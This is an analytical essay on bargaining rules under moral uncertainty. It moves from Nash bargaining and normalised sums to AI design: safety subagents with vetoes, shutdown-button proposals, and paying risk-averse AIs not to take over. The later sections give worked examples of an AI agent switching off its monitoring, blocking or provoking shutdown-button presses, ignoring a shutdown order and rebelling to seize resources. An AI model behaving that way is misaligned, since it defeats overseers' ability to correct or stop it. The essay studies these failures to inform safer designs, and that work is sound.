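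The best-known bargaining rules put cautious players at a disadvantage, but this isn't inherent to bargaining. *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and Risk Sensitivity* (Lahiri, 1988) describes a rule under which greater risk aversion helps the player and hurts every opponent. The rule also gives a player more when that player's disagreement utility rises. This property can't explain why caution helps, because *Risk Sensitivity in Bargaining and A Monotone Solution to Nashs bargaining Problem* (Lahiri, 1988) finds the usual disadvantage under another rule that responds to the disagreement point.

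In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves suggests testing whether other bargaining rules behave differently from Nash's when the parties are moral theories. One difficulty with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is that it has no obvious place for credences. The donor could make each theory's satisfaction proportional to her credence in it, which splits the money 60/40 when both theories are linear. But if she then describes the health theory as two identical theories with 30% credence each, the three levels of satisfaction must be in the ratio 3 : 3 : 4. The same money satisfies both copies, so global health's share drops from 60% to 43%. The Nash rule avoids this because it uses credences as exponents, and the two copies' exponents add up to the original 0.6.

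### When credences are unequal

The comparison so far assumes equal credences, which hides the largest difference between sums and products. With two linear theories, a sum normalised by range gives the whole budget to the more credible one. It splits the budget only if the theories' utility functions are curved.

| Credence in the health theory | Nash, linear | Nash, square root | Range sum, linear | Range sum, square root |
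|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 0% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | any share | 25% |
| 60% | 60% | 43% | 100% | 56% |
| 70% | 70% | 54% | 100% | 100% |

The entries are global health's share against a linear rival. Under the Nash rule, caution reduces the health theory's share in every row. Under the normalised sum, caution reduces that share by 44 percentage points at 60% credence but raises it by 11 points at 40%. The theory gains when it is in the minority because caution makes its first few dollars worth more to it than the same dollars are to its rival.

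At 60% credence, the square-root theory gets more from the sum than from the Nash rule, despite the larger loss. A donor who mainly wants to protect a cautious theory in which she has fairly high credence might therefore choose the sum. But she would have to accept that its allocation changes sharply with credence. A rise in credence from 40% to 60% multiplies global health's share by five, and at two thirds the rival theory gets nothing.

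The sum is also unstable near a tie. With equal credences and two linear theories, the sum ranks every division equally. If one theory becomes slightly cautious, with utility x^0.99, the sum gives it a 37% share, whereas the Nash rule gives it 49.7%.

When there are only two options, however, both approaches ignore how serious a wrong might be. If the theories disagree, normalising makes the difference between the options the same size for each theory, so a normalised sum follows the more credible theory. Greaves considers someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. The Nash rule has this person eat meat with 90% probability, and a sum normalised over the two options has them eat it for certain.

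Adding a hopeless option can change which option wins under both the Nash rule and a sum normalised by range. The rat-injection proposal, which made the Nash rule switch Abdullah's grant from disease eradication to cash transfers, has the same effect on the normalised sum. Without the proposal, eradication beats cash transfers by 1.4 to 1. With it, the range on the all-species theory grows from 10 to 70, and cash transfers win by 1.86 to 1.83. Considering only options on the Pareto frontier fixes this problem for both rules, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the two roughly equal on this point.

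A theory on which nothing matters also causes problems for both rules. Its gain is zero whatever the donor does, so the Nash product is always zero, which Greaves lists among the approach's open problems. A normalised sum would have to divide by zero, because the theory's values have no spread. The donor can drop such a theory from either calculation. But if the theory has even a very slight preference, both rules give that preference the full weight of her credence in the theory.

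### Caution between theories

The logarithm explains why the Nash rule is cautious between theories and yet gives cautious theories less. The rule first averages each theory's gain over uncertain facts, then takes the logarithm, and then averages over theories. Taking the logarithm before averaging over theories penalises divisions that leave any theory with little. But the logarithm of √h is ½ log h, so a cautious theory whose gain is √h has half as much weight in the division as a theory whose gain is h.

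Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that this is the wrong kind of caution. Suppose one project has a utility of 5 on both theories for certain. Another has an even chance of a utility of 10 on both or 0 on both, depending on some fact. The Nash rule ranks the two projects equally. This might surprise someone drawn to compromise because it feels safe, since the gamble could end terribly according to every theory.

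This is less damaging than it sounds, because the utilities mean that both theories are indifferent between the two projects. If the rule ranked the first project higher, it would be cautious about facts in a way that neither theory endorses. Expected choiceworthiness also ranks the projects equally.

The same reply applies in part to the coin-toss objection that, with linear theories, the Nash rule ranks a sure 60/40 split equal to a weighted coin toss for the entire budget. Expected choiceworthiness also ranks the two equally, but only the Nash rule ranks both first. A donor who uses the Nash rule because she likes splitting has to explain why the coin toss would do just as well.

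A concave theory breaks the tie. If the health theory has square-root utility and 60% credence, the 60/40 split has a product of

0.6^0.3 × 0.4^0.4 ≈ 0.595

The coin toss still has a product of 0.6^0.6 × 0.4^0.4, or about 0.510, because a 60% chance of the whole budget is worth 0.6 on either kind of utility. The curve gives the donor a reason to prefer the sure split, but it also moves the best division to 43/57, where the product is 0.620.

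She can keep both the preference for splitting and the 60/40 division if the two theories are equally cautious. With square-root utility on both sides, the Nash rule selects 60/40 with a product of 0.714, well above the coin toss's. A sum normalised by range would also split the money, giving 69% to global health. So people who like 60/40 and dislike the coin toss may be assuming that both causes face diminishing returns at a similar rate. That assumption would fit the Nash rule better than the two cases philosophers usually discuss, in which both theories are linear or only one is concave.

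The strength of the coin-toss objection also depends on what people actually prefer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the evidence that people feel drawn to splitting as anecdotal, and they expect, rather than show, that people would be less happy with the coin. Greaves adds that the pull towards splitting seems just as strong when the doubt is about facts. A donor who can't tell which of two malaria charities saves more lives may also want to give to both. The Nash rule doesn't support her splitting the money, because she has only one moral theory, which either is indifferent between the charities or prefers one of them. If the same feeling explains both cases, it is weak evidence for a rule that applies only to moral doubt.

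In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leaned towards expected choiceworthiness over Nash bargaining for two reasons: caution between theories and the problem of small worlds. In the published version of 2024, they do not choose between the two approaches. They find that the Nash model does much of what people hoped a bargaining approach would do, and that a suitably normalised version of expected choiceworthiness does too.

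### The argument for a single sum

A more general argument holds that any rational rule must be a sum. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, base it on a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups of people. Suppose that every moral theory obeys expected utility theory and that the decision-maker's overall preferences do too. Suppose also that whenever every theory ranks one gamble at least as high as another, the decision-maker does the same. Then her overall utility must be

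U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

where none of the weights c₁ to cₙ is negative.

The theorem says nothing about how large the weights should be. Expected choiceworthiness satisfies it with weights equal to the credences, and following one's favourite theory satisfies it with a weight of 1 on that theory and 0 on the rest. It doesn't rule out any single Nash choice either. The Nash solution is always on the Pareto frontier, and every point there maximises some weighted sum. If the frontier is smooth at the solution, the weights are

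cᵢ = pᵢ / (uᵢ − dᵢ)

The Nash choice also maximises a weighted sum in which a theory gets more weight the less it has gained. The problem is that these weights change from one decision to the next.

Hänni and Popper illustrate this with two decisions and two theories, which we can take to be equally credible. In the first decision, option A has a utility of 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, and option B has the reverse. The Nash solution is a coin toss between A and B, which maximises a weighted sum of the two theories' utilities only if the weights are equal. The second decision is the same except that A has a utility of 2 on the first theory. The Nash solution is again a coin toss, but it now maximises a weighted sum only if the second theory has twice the weight of the first. No single set of positive weights makes the coin toss optimal in both decisions.

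If utilities add up across the two decisions, this inconsistency leaves the first theory worse off without benefiting the second. The coin tosses give the first theory 1.5 on average and the second theory 1, whereas choosing B in the first decision and A in the second would give them 2 and 1.

A defender of bargaining can reply that the donor should strike one bargain over both decisions. The Nash rule then selects B followed by A, and one set of weights applies to everything the bargain covers. This answers the charge of waste, as long as the donor can foresee both decisions.

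The argument also counts against many normalised sums. If the donor rescales by range within each decision, the first theory's 2 in the second decision becomes 1, and the rule ranks A and B equally both times. She could therefore choose A and then B, for totals of 1 and 1, when she could have had 2 and 1. To satisfy Hänni and Popper's condition, she has to fix the scale once for all decisions, perhaps by measuring the spread over all possible options. The theorem supports keeping the exchange rate constant but doesn't determine what the rate should be.

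Kaczmarek and colleagues reject the analogy that defenders of expected choiceworthiness usually draw between moral uncertainty and uncertainty about facts. Christian Tarsney calls treating the two differently without need "inelegant and undermotivated". Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the outcomes of a factual gamble have a common measure, such as dollars in a casino, which moral theories may lack. They also think a rule for moral uncertainty should look for the best compromise between theories rather than the best gamble on which is true.

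On this view, the decision-maker need not obey expected utility theory, and the axiom she gives up is independence, which rules out preferring a coin toss to either of two equally good options. Hänni and Popper note that it is the only assumption of their theorem that the Nash rule violates. Independence is hard to deny for a person choosing by a single set of values, but easier to deny when the aim is to treat two opposed theories evenly, because a coin toss gives each of them a chance and an outright choice does not. However, this defence is strongest where a coin toss is the only way to compromise, and people often find that kind of compromise least attractive.

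Hänni and Popper also extend the argument to someone who learns from moral intuitions over time, using a result by Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. They treat an intuition as a fallible measurement that theories can predict well or badly. Each theory's weight in the sum is then its initial weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the intuitions the person later had. For example, suppose two theories start with equal weights, and someone finds that killing an animal seems wrong to her. If one theory gave this intuition a 90% probability and the other 30%, their weights are now in the ratio 3 to 1. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and a donor who uses the Nash rule could update her exponents in the same way. A theory's caution would reduce its exponent only if it made the theory worse at predicting her intuitions.

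### Variance voting in machines

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried rules of this kind on artificial agents in small grid worlds based on trolley problems. Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent to maximise a single reward. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced this reward with a choiceworthiness function for each moral theory, and looked for ways to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever scale its function used.

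Ecoffet and Lehman's "Nash voting" is named after Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no participant can do better by changing only its own strategy, and is different from the Nash bargaining solution. Each theory has a budget of votes to spend for or against actions as an episode unfolds, and the agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted total. The theories learn to vote strategically. A theory with a very slight preference may spend all its votes on it, so an excellent compromise that is nobody's first choice can't win. A theory also doesn't gain influence when more is at stake for it, because it has no reason to save votes in an episode that matters little. The Nash product, by contrast, favours compromises. Ecoffet and Lehman also found it hard to get stable results from Nash voting.

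Their second method, variance voting, takes the votes directly from the theories' utilities, which leaves no room for strategy. Let Qᵢ(a) be the total choiceworthiness that theory i expects if the agent takes action a now and follows the compromise policy afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

C₁ × (Q₁(a) − μ₁)/σ₁ + C₂ × (Q₂(a) − μ₂)/σ₂ + …

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and μᵢ is its average Q over the available actions. To find σᵢ, the method takes the variance of Qᵢ across actions, averages it over the situations the agent meets, and takes the square root. A theory's scale therefore stays the same from one situation to the next, so its vote counts for more in situations where more is at stake for it. The method has a weakness that other normalised sums share, and in the experiments Nash voting was less easily swayed by irrelevant options.

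The earlier example of ten choices shows how variance voting would treat a component that is cautious in the sense of giving priority to avoiding harm. This component has 91 points at stake on the dangerous choice and 1 on each of the others, while its rival has 10 on every choice. If the agent meets each choice equally often, σ is 14.4 for the cautious component and 5 for its rival. Dividing the stakes by σ makes the dangerous choice worth 6.3 to the cautious component and 2 to its rival, and each ordinary choice worth 0.07 and 2. With equal credences, the cautious component decides the dangerous choice and its rival decides the other nine, exactly as in a Nash bargain over all ten.

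The methods give different results when the cautious component has little credence. Under variance voting, it controls the dangerous choice only if its credence is above 24%, and below that its rival decides everything. Under the pooled Nash bargain, 10% is enough for full control, and with 5% it still decides the dangerous choice half of the time. A sum normalised by the range of the whole package has nearly the same threshold as the Nash bargain, but gives the component nothing below it.

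Making the danger worse would hardly change these thresholds. If the dangerous choice were worth 9,100 points to the cautious component instead of 91, σ would rise almost in proportion, and the rescaled stake would still be 6.3. None of the three rules depends on the size of a theory's numbers, so an alarmist component can't take over by exaggerating. For the same reason, a component with 5% credence can't secure the dangerous choice under any of them by correctly pointing out that the harm would be a hundred times greater than anyone had thought.

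## Safety-minded subagents inside an AI system

A designer could give an AI system's safety component more influence over serious dangers by changing the shape of that component's utility function, provided that the system's components actually bargain with each other.

Some systems would contain a safety-minded subagent because the designer writes it into the program. The earlier results about curvature then apply exactly, because the machine computes the Nash formula. Ecoffet and Lehman also wrote moral theories explicitly into their agents, but those agents combined the theories by voting rather than by Nash bargaining.

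Even in a system where nobody has specified a bargain, training might leave several drives, such as finishing tasks and avoiding harm, and the system might behave as if it were following a bargain between them. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo proposes thinking of AI systems in roughly this way. He calls the idea speculative and vague, and supports it mainly with analogies, such as a person who honours the wishes of their younger self, or the United States as a coalition of states. These analogies help explain the idea, but they are not observations of trained systems.

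Even clear evidence that an AI system has competing drives wouldn't show that it combines them by maximising a Nash product. It might instead maximise a weighted sum, or act on whichever drive the situation triggers most strongly. Any single Nash choice also maximises some weighted sum, so a researcher would have to observe many decisions and check whether the implied weights shift towards the drive that has gained least. Without such a result for a particular system, it is only a hypothesis that its cautious drive loses influence in the way the Nash formula predicts.

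### A limited share or a veto

Suppose a designer combines a task component and a safety component in an agent that writes software. In one design, the safety component values safety by degrees, with diminishing returns. For example, it might value the share of computing time the agent spends checking its own work. In an earlier example, a component with utility 1 − e^(−10x) got 22% of a budget, which was enough to satisfy most of its aims.

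The weakness of this design is that a large enough task gain can outweigh a loss of safety. Suppose one plan leaves the agent's monitoring on, with gains of 1 for the task component and 0.9 for the safety component. Another plan switches the monitoring off, with gains of 10 and 0.5. With equal weights, the products are 0.9 and 5, so the agent switches the monitoring off.

In the other design, the safety component's utility equals its disagreement level whenever the agent takes a forbidden action, such as switching off its monitoring. The safety component's gain is then zero, so the Nash product is zero however much the task component gains. Even a safety component with 1% of the weight therefore has a veto, because zero to the power of 0.01 is still zero.

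However, the veto rules out only plans that are certain to cross the line, because the Nash rule multiplies expected utilities. Let the safety component's utility be 1 if the agent stays behind the line and 0 if it crosses, with a disagreement utility of 0. A plan with a 10% chance of crossing then has an expected safety gain of 0.9. With equal weights, the agent prefers this plan to a safe one if it raises the task gain by more than about 11%. With only 1% of the weight on safety, the agent would accept a 99% chance of crossing in return for a task gain about 5% larger.

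The designer can turn the veto into a limit on risk by raising the disagreement utility. If that utility is 0.99, the safety component's gain is 0.01 minus the probability of crossing the line, so the rule excludes every plan with a risk of 1% or more. The gain shrinks as the risk approaches the limit, which gives the agent a reason to stay well below it. But if every plan has a risk of 1% or more, no plan qualifies, and the formula doesn't identify the least dangerous one. The designer therefore has to specify what the agent does when the components can't agree.

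### Two subagents and a shutdown button

A shutdown order is an obvious place to draw such a line. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

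In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell suggest using two subagents that each have a veto. They start from a simple problem that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, had studied and failed to solve. The AI takes one action, someone then presses a shutdown button or doesn't, and the AI takes a second action after observing the button. One subagent has a utility function for the ordinary task, and the other has one for shutting down. If either vetoes an action, the AI takes a default action instead.

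The subagents also plan as though nothing anyone does will affect whether the button is pressed. The task subagent assumes it will stay unpressed, and the shutdown subagent assumes it will be pressed. Each can therefore promise the other full control in a situation that it treats as impossible. The shutdown subagent takes over if someone presses the button, and otherwise the task subagent stays in charge.

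The veto keeps shutdown possible even before anyone presses the button. Suppose the task subagent wants to build a second AI that pursues the task and resists shutdown. The shutdown subagent would probably rank this below the default action and reject it. Wentworth and Lorell also argue that the AI has no reason to manipulate the button, since both subagents act as though nothing can affect it, but they are less confident of this claim than of their others.

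The proposal leaves open how the subagents reach an agreement, but suggests giving most of the bargaining power to the task subagent. People could then see what the system does when it mostly pursues the task, while still being able to stop it. One commenter objected that bargaining power means little when each subagent has a veto, because either could threaten to reject everything unless it got an equal share.

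This objection would be much weaker if the designer used a weighted Nash product. Each subagent would get at least what it gets under the default action, and the weights would determine how the subagents divided any further gains. The program would calculate the settlement, so the subagents could not make threats. This is an inference from the Nash rule, whereas Wentworth and Lorell imagine the subagents negotiating and making contracts.

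On the same assumption, a cautious shutdown subagent would lose out only on the first action. The subagents don't compete over the second action, because each gives up control only where it expects to lose nothing, so curvature can't reduce either one's share. They do compete over the first. Suppose the first action divides effort between the task and keeping shutdown easy, and the default gives neither subagent anything. With 5% of the weight, the shutdown subagent gets 5% of the effort if its utility is linear in that effort, and 2.6% if its utility is the square root of that effort.

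The default action causes more trouble. If the default is to do nothing, the side that likes this best can veto any alternative, as with the dam. Wentworth and Lorell recognise that the AI will never act unless the shutdown subagent prefers some alternative to doing nothing.

The false assumptions about the button also cause problems. Neither subagent has a reason to keep the button working, because both act as though its state is already settled. The shutdown subagent helps prevent the AI from building successors that ignore the button, but it wouldn't object if the AI removed the button. An outsider could also win money from the AI by betting that the button will go down when a person presses it, since the AI treats the two events as unrelated.

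One commenter on the proposal suggests that the two subagents may together behave like a single expected utility maximiser. The probability it assigns to a button press would then depend mostly on the subagents' relative bargaining power. If so, giving the task subagent 95% of the power would make the system plan as if the button were about 95% likely to stay unpressed, regardless of the evidence.

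The vetoes become a bigger problem as subagents are added. To allow for the button being pressed at any time, Wentworth and Lorell would add a subagent for each moment at which someone might first press it. A commenter described an investment that costs 1 unit now and returns 10 units in every later period. A subagent that expects shutdown in the second period would count only the cost, and might veto the investment. The reply was that this depends on how the shutdown utility function values the investment, which needn't match its value for the task.

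Another commenter doubted that the approach could control an AI's behaviour in detail, because that would require an enormous number of subagents with vetoes. For illustration, if each of a hundred subagents had an independent 5% chance of rejecting a plan, all of them would accept the plan only 0.6% of the time.

### A product that secures shutdown but not the button

*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* tests a more specific version of the idea. It uses the same two-step problem, but the agent maximises the expected product of a task utility and a shutdown utility, both between 0 and 1. If someone presses the button, the shutdown utility is 1 if the agent shuts down and 0 if it doesn't. If nobody presses the button, the shutdown utility is a fixed value c.

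Once someone has pressed the button, any action other than shutting down has a product of zero, however much it would achieve for the task. Shutting down has a positive product as long as its task utility is above zero, so under that condition the system shuts down. The post describes this condition as undesirable because the designer would like to be free to choose any task utility.

However, the product also depends on whether someone presses the button, so the agent can gain by making the case with the higher product more likely. The illustrative figures below assume a task utility of 0.2 if the agent shuts down and 0.8 if it continues.

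| Value of c | Product if pressed | Product if not pressed | The agent's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | Cause a press |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Prevent a press |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Leave the button alone |

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will press the button if the agent doesn't interfere. With c at 1, the expected product is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. If the agent can block the button completely by giving up 0.05 in task utility, the expected product rises to 0.75, so it blocks the button. With c at 0.1, leaving the button alone has an expected product of only 0.092. The agent would rather make sure that someone presses the button, even if this lowers the task utility after shutdown from 0.2 to 0.15.

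The incentive disappears if the two products are equal, but this would usually be a coincidence. In the example, they are equal only if c is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If a different first action led to task utilities of 0.15 with shutdown and 0.9 without it, c would have to be 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17. The designer would have to adjust the utilities for every first action to keep the products equal. Nate Soares and colleagues had already studied this approach, known as utility indifference, and found problems with it.

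The post's result covers the unweighted product, although its author has looked briefly at unequal weights and expects similar problems. Another bargaining rule, such as Kalai–Smorodinsky, might do better. The post isn't meant to refute Wentworth and Lorell, whose subagents plan with different assumptions about the button. The author suspects that the trouble may come from treating the combined agent as a utility maximiser, which fits Thornley's finding that the difficulty arises for a broad range of agents.

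Another limit is that the post's formula differs from the Nash rule used in the rest of the literature. The post's agent multiplies the two utilities in each outcome and then averages the products, while the usual rule averages each utility first and then multiplies the averages. Switching to the usual rule wouldn't solve the problem, since it also favours blocking the button in the first example and causing a press in the second.

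The usual rule can even undermine obedience. Let c be 1, keep the 10% chance of a press, and suppose that ignoring the button gives a task utility of 0.8. If the task component has 90% of the weight, the weighted product is 0.76 for a plan to obey and 0.81 for a plan to ignore the button. The shutdown component already does well in the 90% of cases where nobody presses the button, so a small chance of disobedience lowers the product only slightly.

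If the agent bargains again after a press, the Nash product of disobedience is zero once more, so the agent shuts down. Wentworth and Lorell's assumptions should prevent the problem even when the agent settles its plan in advance. Their shutdown subagent treats the press as certain, so it regards a plan to ignore the button as certain failure.

### Where a subagent's influence comes from

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* restates Scott Garrabrant's theory of geometric rationality more mechanically. The theory treats a single agent as a combination of several utility functions. The agent takes a geometric average of their expected utilities, which amounts to the weighted Nash product, so each function's influence depends on its weight and zero point.

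A party's influence in one situation also depends on how well it expects to do in others. In Garrabrant's example, Alice and Bob are a couple who would move to Boston, because Bob's preference for Boston is stronger than Alice's for Atlanta. Bob then learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. The couple now choose Atlanta if he doesn't get the job, because Bob already expects to do so well. Similarly, a safety component that usually gets its way could have the least influence in the one situation where its designer especially needs it.

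The theory does not correct for risk aversion, so concave utility still lowers a component's share. But Garrabrant offers another way to represent a component whose goal is a steady supply of something, and it has a very different effect.

In one example, a person puts two thirds of the weight on saving the world and one third on playing video games. The world is equally likely to be any of five kinds, and an hour of work achieves one unit in the first kind, two in the second, and so on up to five. If the games component cares only about total playing time, maximizing the Nash product gives it all of the time in the first two kinds of world and none in the other three, so the person plays 40% of the time on average.

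Garrabrant thinks this handles the wish to play badly, because a person in one world gets no enjoyment from games played in another. He therefore replaces the games component with five local ones, each caring about a single world and having a fifth of the original weight. They get 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20% of the time in their own worlds, or 46% on average.

The usual way to represent a wish for steadiness is with a concave utility function. If a single games component's utility is the sum of the square roots of its playing time in the five worlds, it also gets some time in every world, but its average falls to 33%. So the same wish can raise a component's share if the designer represents it with several local components, or lower it if the designer uses one component with a concave utility function. This comparison is an inference, and Garrabrant doesn't present his method as a remedy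 for risk aversion. Still, a designer who wants some safety checks in every situation could give each situation its own safety component without adding to the total weight.

In Ngo's account, an agent's goals behave like subagents that protect their own interests and bargain with a higher-level goal of making the agent's values simpler and more systematic. He gives no formula for influence, but says a goal can keep its influence because it secured a good position early, even if other subagents later become much more capable. He compares this to the effect his own childhood goals still have on him.

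Conditions outside the AI system can also affect a subagent's influence. A subagent that shares human aims might gain influence because it could warn people about the others, even if it never does. The possibility of a warning improves what it can expect if the subagents reach no agreement.

Ngo doesn't discuss risk aversion, but if his account is right, a cautious drive might accept poor terms early in training and be unable to improve them later. It might also benefit from early agreements that protect it from more capable rivals. Both possibilities assume that the agreements last, and Ngo says that what would stop a later version of an agent from breaking an earlier version's promises is an open problem. He also accepts that it is speculative to suppose subagents understand their situation well enough to bargain.

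### Making the whole AI risk-averse

Cautious bargainers accept modest terms, which can be an advantage for designers who worry about an AI's drives. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that companies should consider training AIs to be risk-averse about money, computing power and other resources. The bargain here is between people and an AI that may have goals they didn't intend.

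Suppose such an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world. If its utility is linear in resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation more attractive. Forethought instead recommends aiming for a utility function such as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This has the same shape as the exponential component's utility. However much the AI wins by taking over, its utility can't exceed 1, so a 50% chance of success is worth at most 0.5. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay as promised, an offer of about $394 is enough. Spread over time, that comes to roughly 10 cents a day.

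Paying an AI to cooperate works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. A sufficiently powerful AI might be almost certain of success, and then no payment would be enough. Forethought answers that weaker AIs will probably come first, and that people could pay them to reveal their real goals or to help make later AIs safe. More caution isn't always better. An extremely risk-averse AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

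Concern about catastrophe could also make an AI disobedient. An AI that cares only about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore recommends combining risk aversion with following instructions and respecting constraints, and warns against combining it with unconstrained welfare maximisation.

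People may also benefit less than Forethought hopes. A cautious AI with hidden goals might refuse every deal, because revealing itself seems risky, and wait until it can take over with near certainty. Risk-averse AIs would also attempt fewer takeovers, so people would see fewer failed ones, which would be more striking evidence of danger than a confession made in return for payment. But that is a poor reason to want bolder AIs, since some of their attempts might succeed.

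The largest uncertainty is whether training with small gambles would affect decisions about world domination. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers used only 32 examples to train GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, to make risk-averse choices. It also reports early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. These results suggest that training can change how a model chooses between gambles, but they don't show whether a cautious drive would prevail over the model's other drives.

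*Risk-Averse AIs* comes closest to that question when it considers paying AIs in points instead of real resources. An AI might be risk-averse about points but also have utility linear in the number of paperclips. It could rebel to get more paperclips, however many points people offered. Forethought conjectures that training with real resources would help, because an AI that valued only paperclips, and valued them linearly, would also be risk-neutral about money if it knew what money could buy.

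The Nash rule suggests what could happen if both drives remained. Suppose people offer the AI a guaranteed $800, which gives the cautious drive 99.97% of its maximum utility. The other drive's utility is linear over all the resources in the universe, so $800 is practically worthless to it. Rebellion has a 50% chance of success and gives each drive an expected utility of about half its maximum. If the drives have equal weights and would both get nothing without an agreement, the rule selects rebellion. If the cautious drive instead has 90% of the weight, the rule selects a lottery with a 20% chance of rebellion.

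The result changes if the AI cooperates and collects its $800 whenever the drives disagree. Rebellion would then be much worse than disagreement for the cautious drive, which could veto rebellion whatever its bargaining weight. So unless cooperation is the default, a drive that would make an AI easy to satisfy on its own may offer little protection against a more ambitious drive. This is an inference from the Nash rule, not a finding about trained models.

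The problem doesn't depend on Nash bargaining. Suppose training leaves an AI with the utility function

1 − e^(−0.01w) + 0.000000001w

The last term represents a very weak linear drive. Forethought suggests training AIs with prizes below $1,000 and then testing them with prizes of up to $100,000. At $100,000, the linear term adds only 0.0001 to the AI's utility, so the AI would still look risk-averse in almost every test. But with a 50% chance of a trillion dollars, the linear term would add 500 to its expected utility, while the cautious part can never contribute more than 1.
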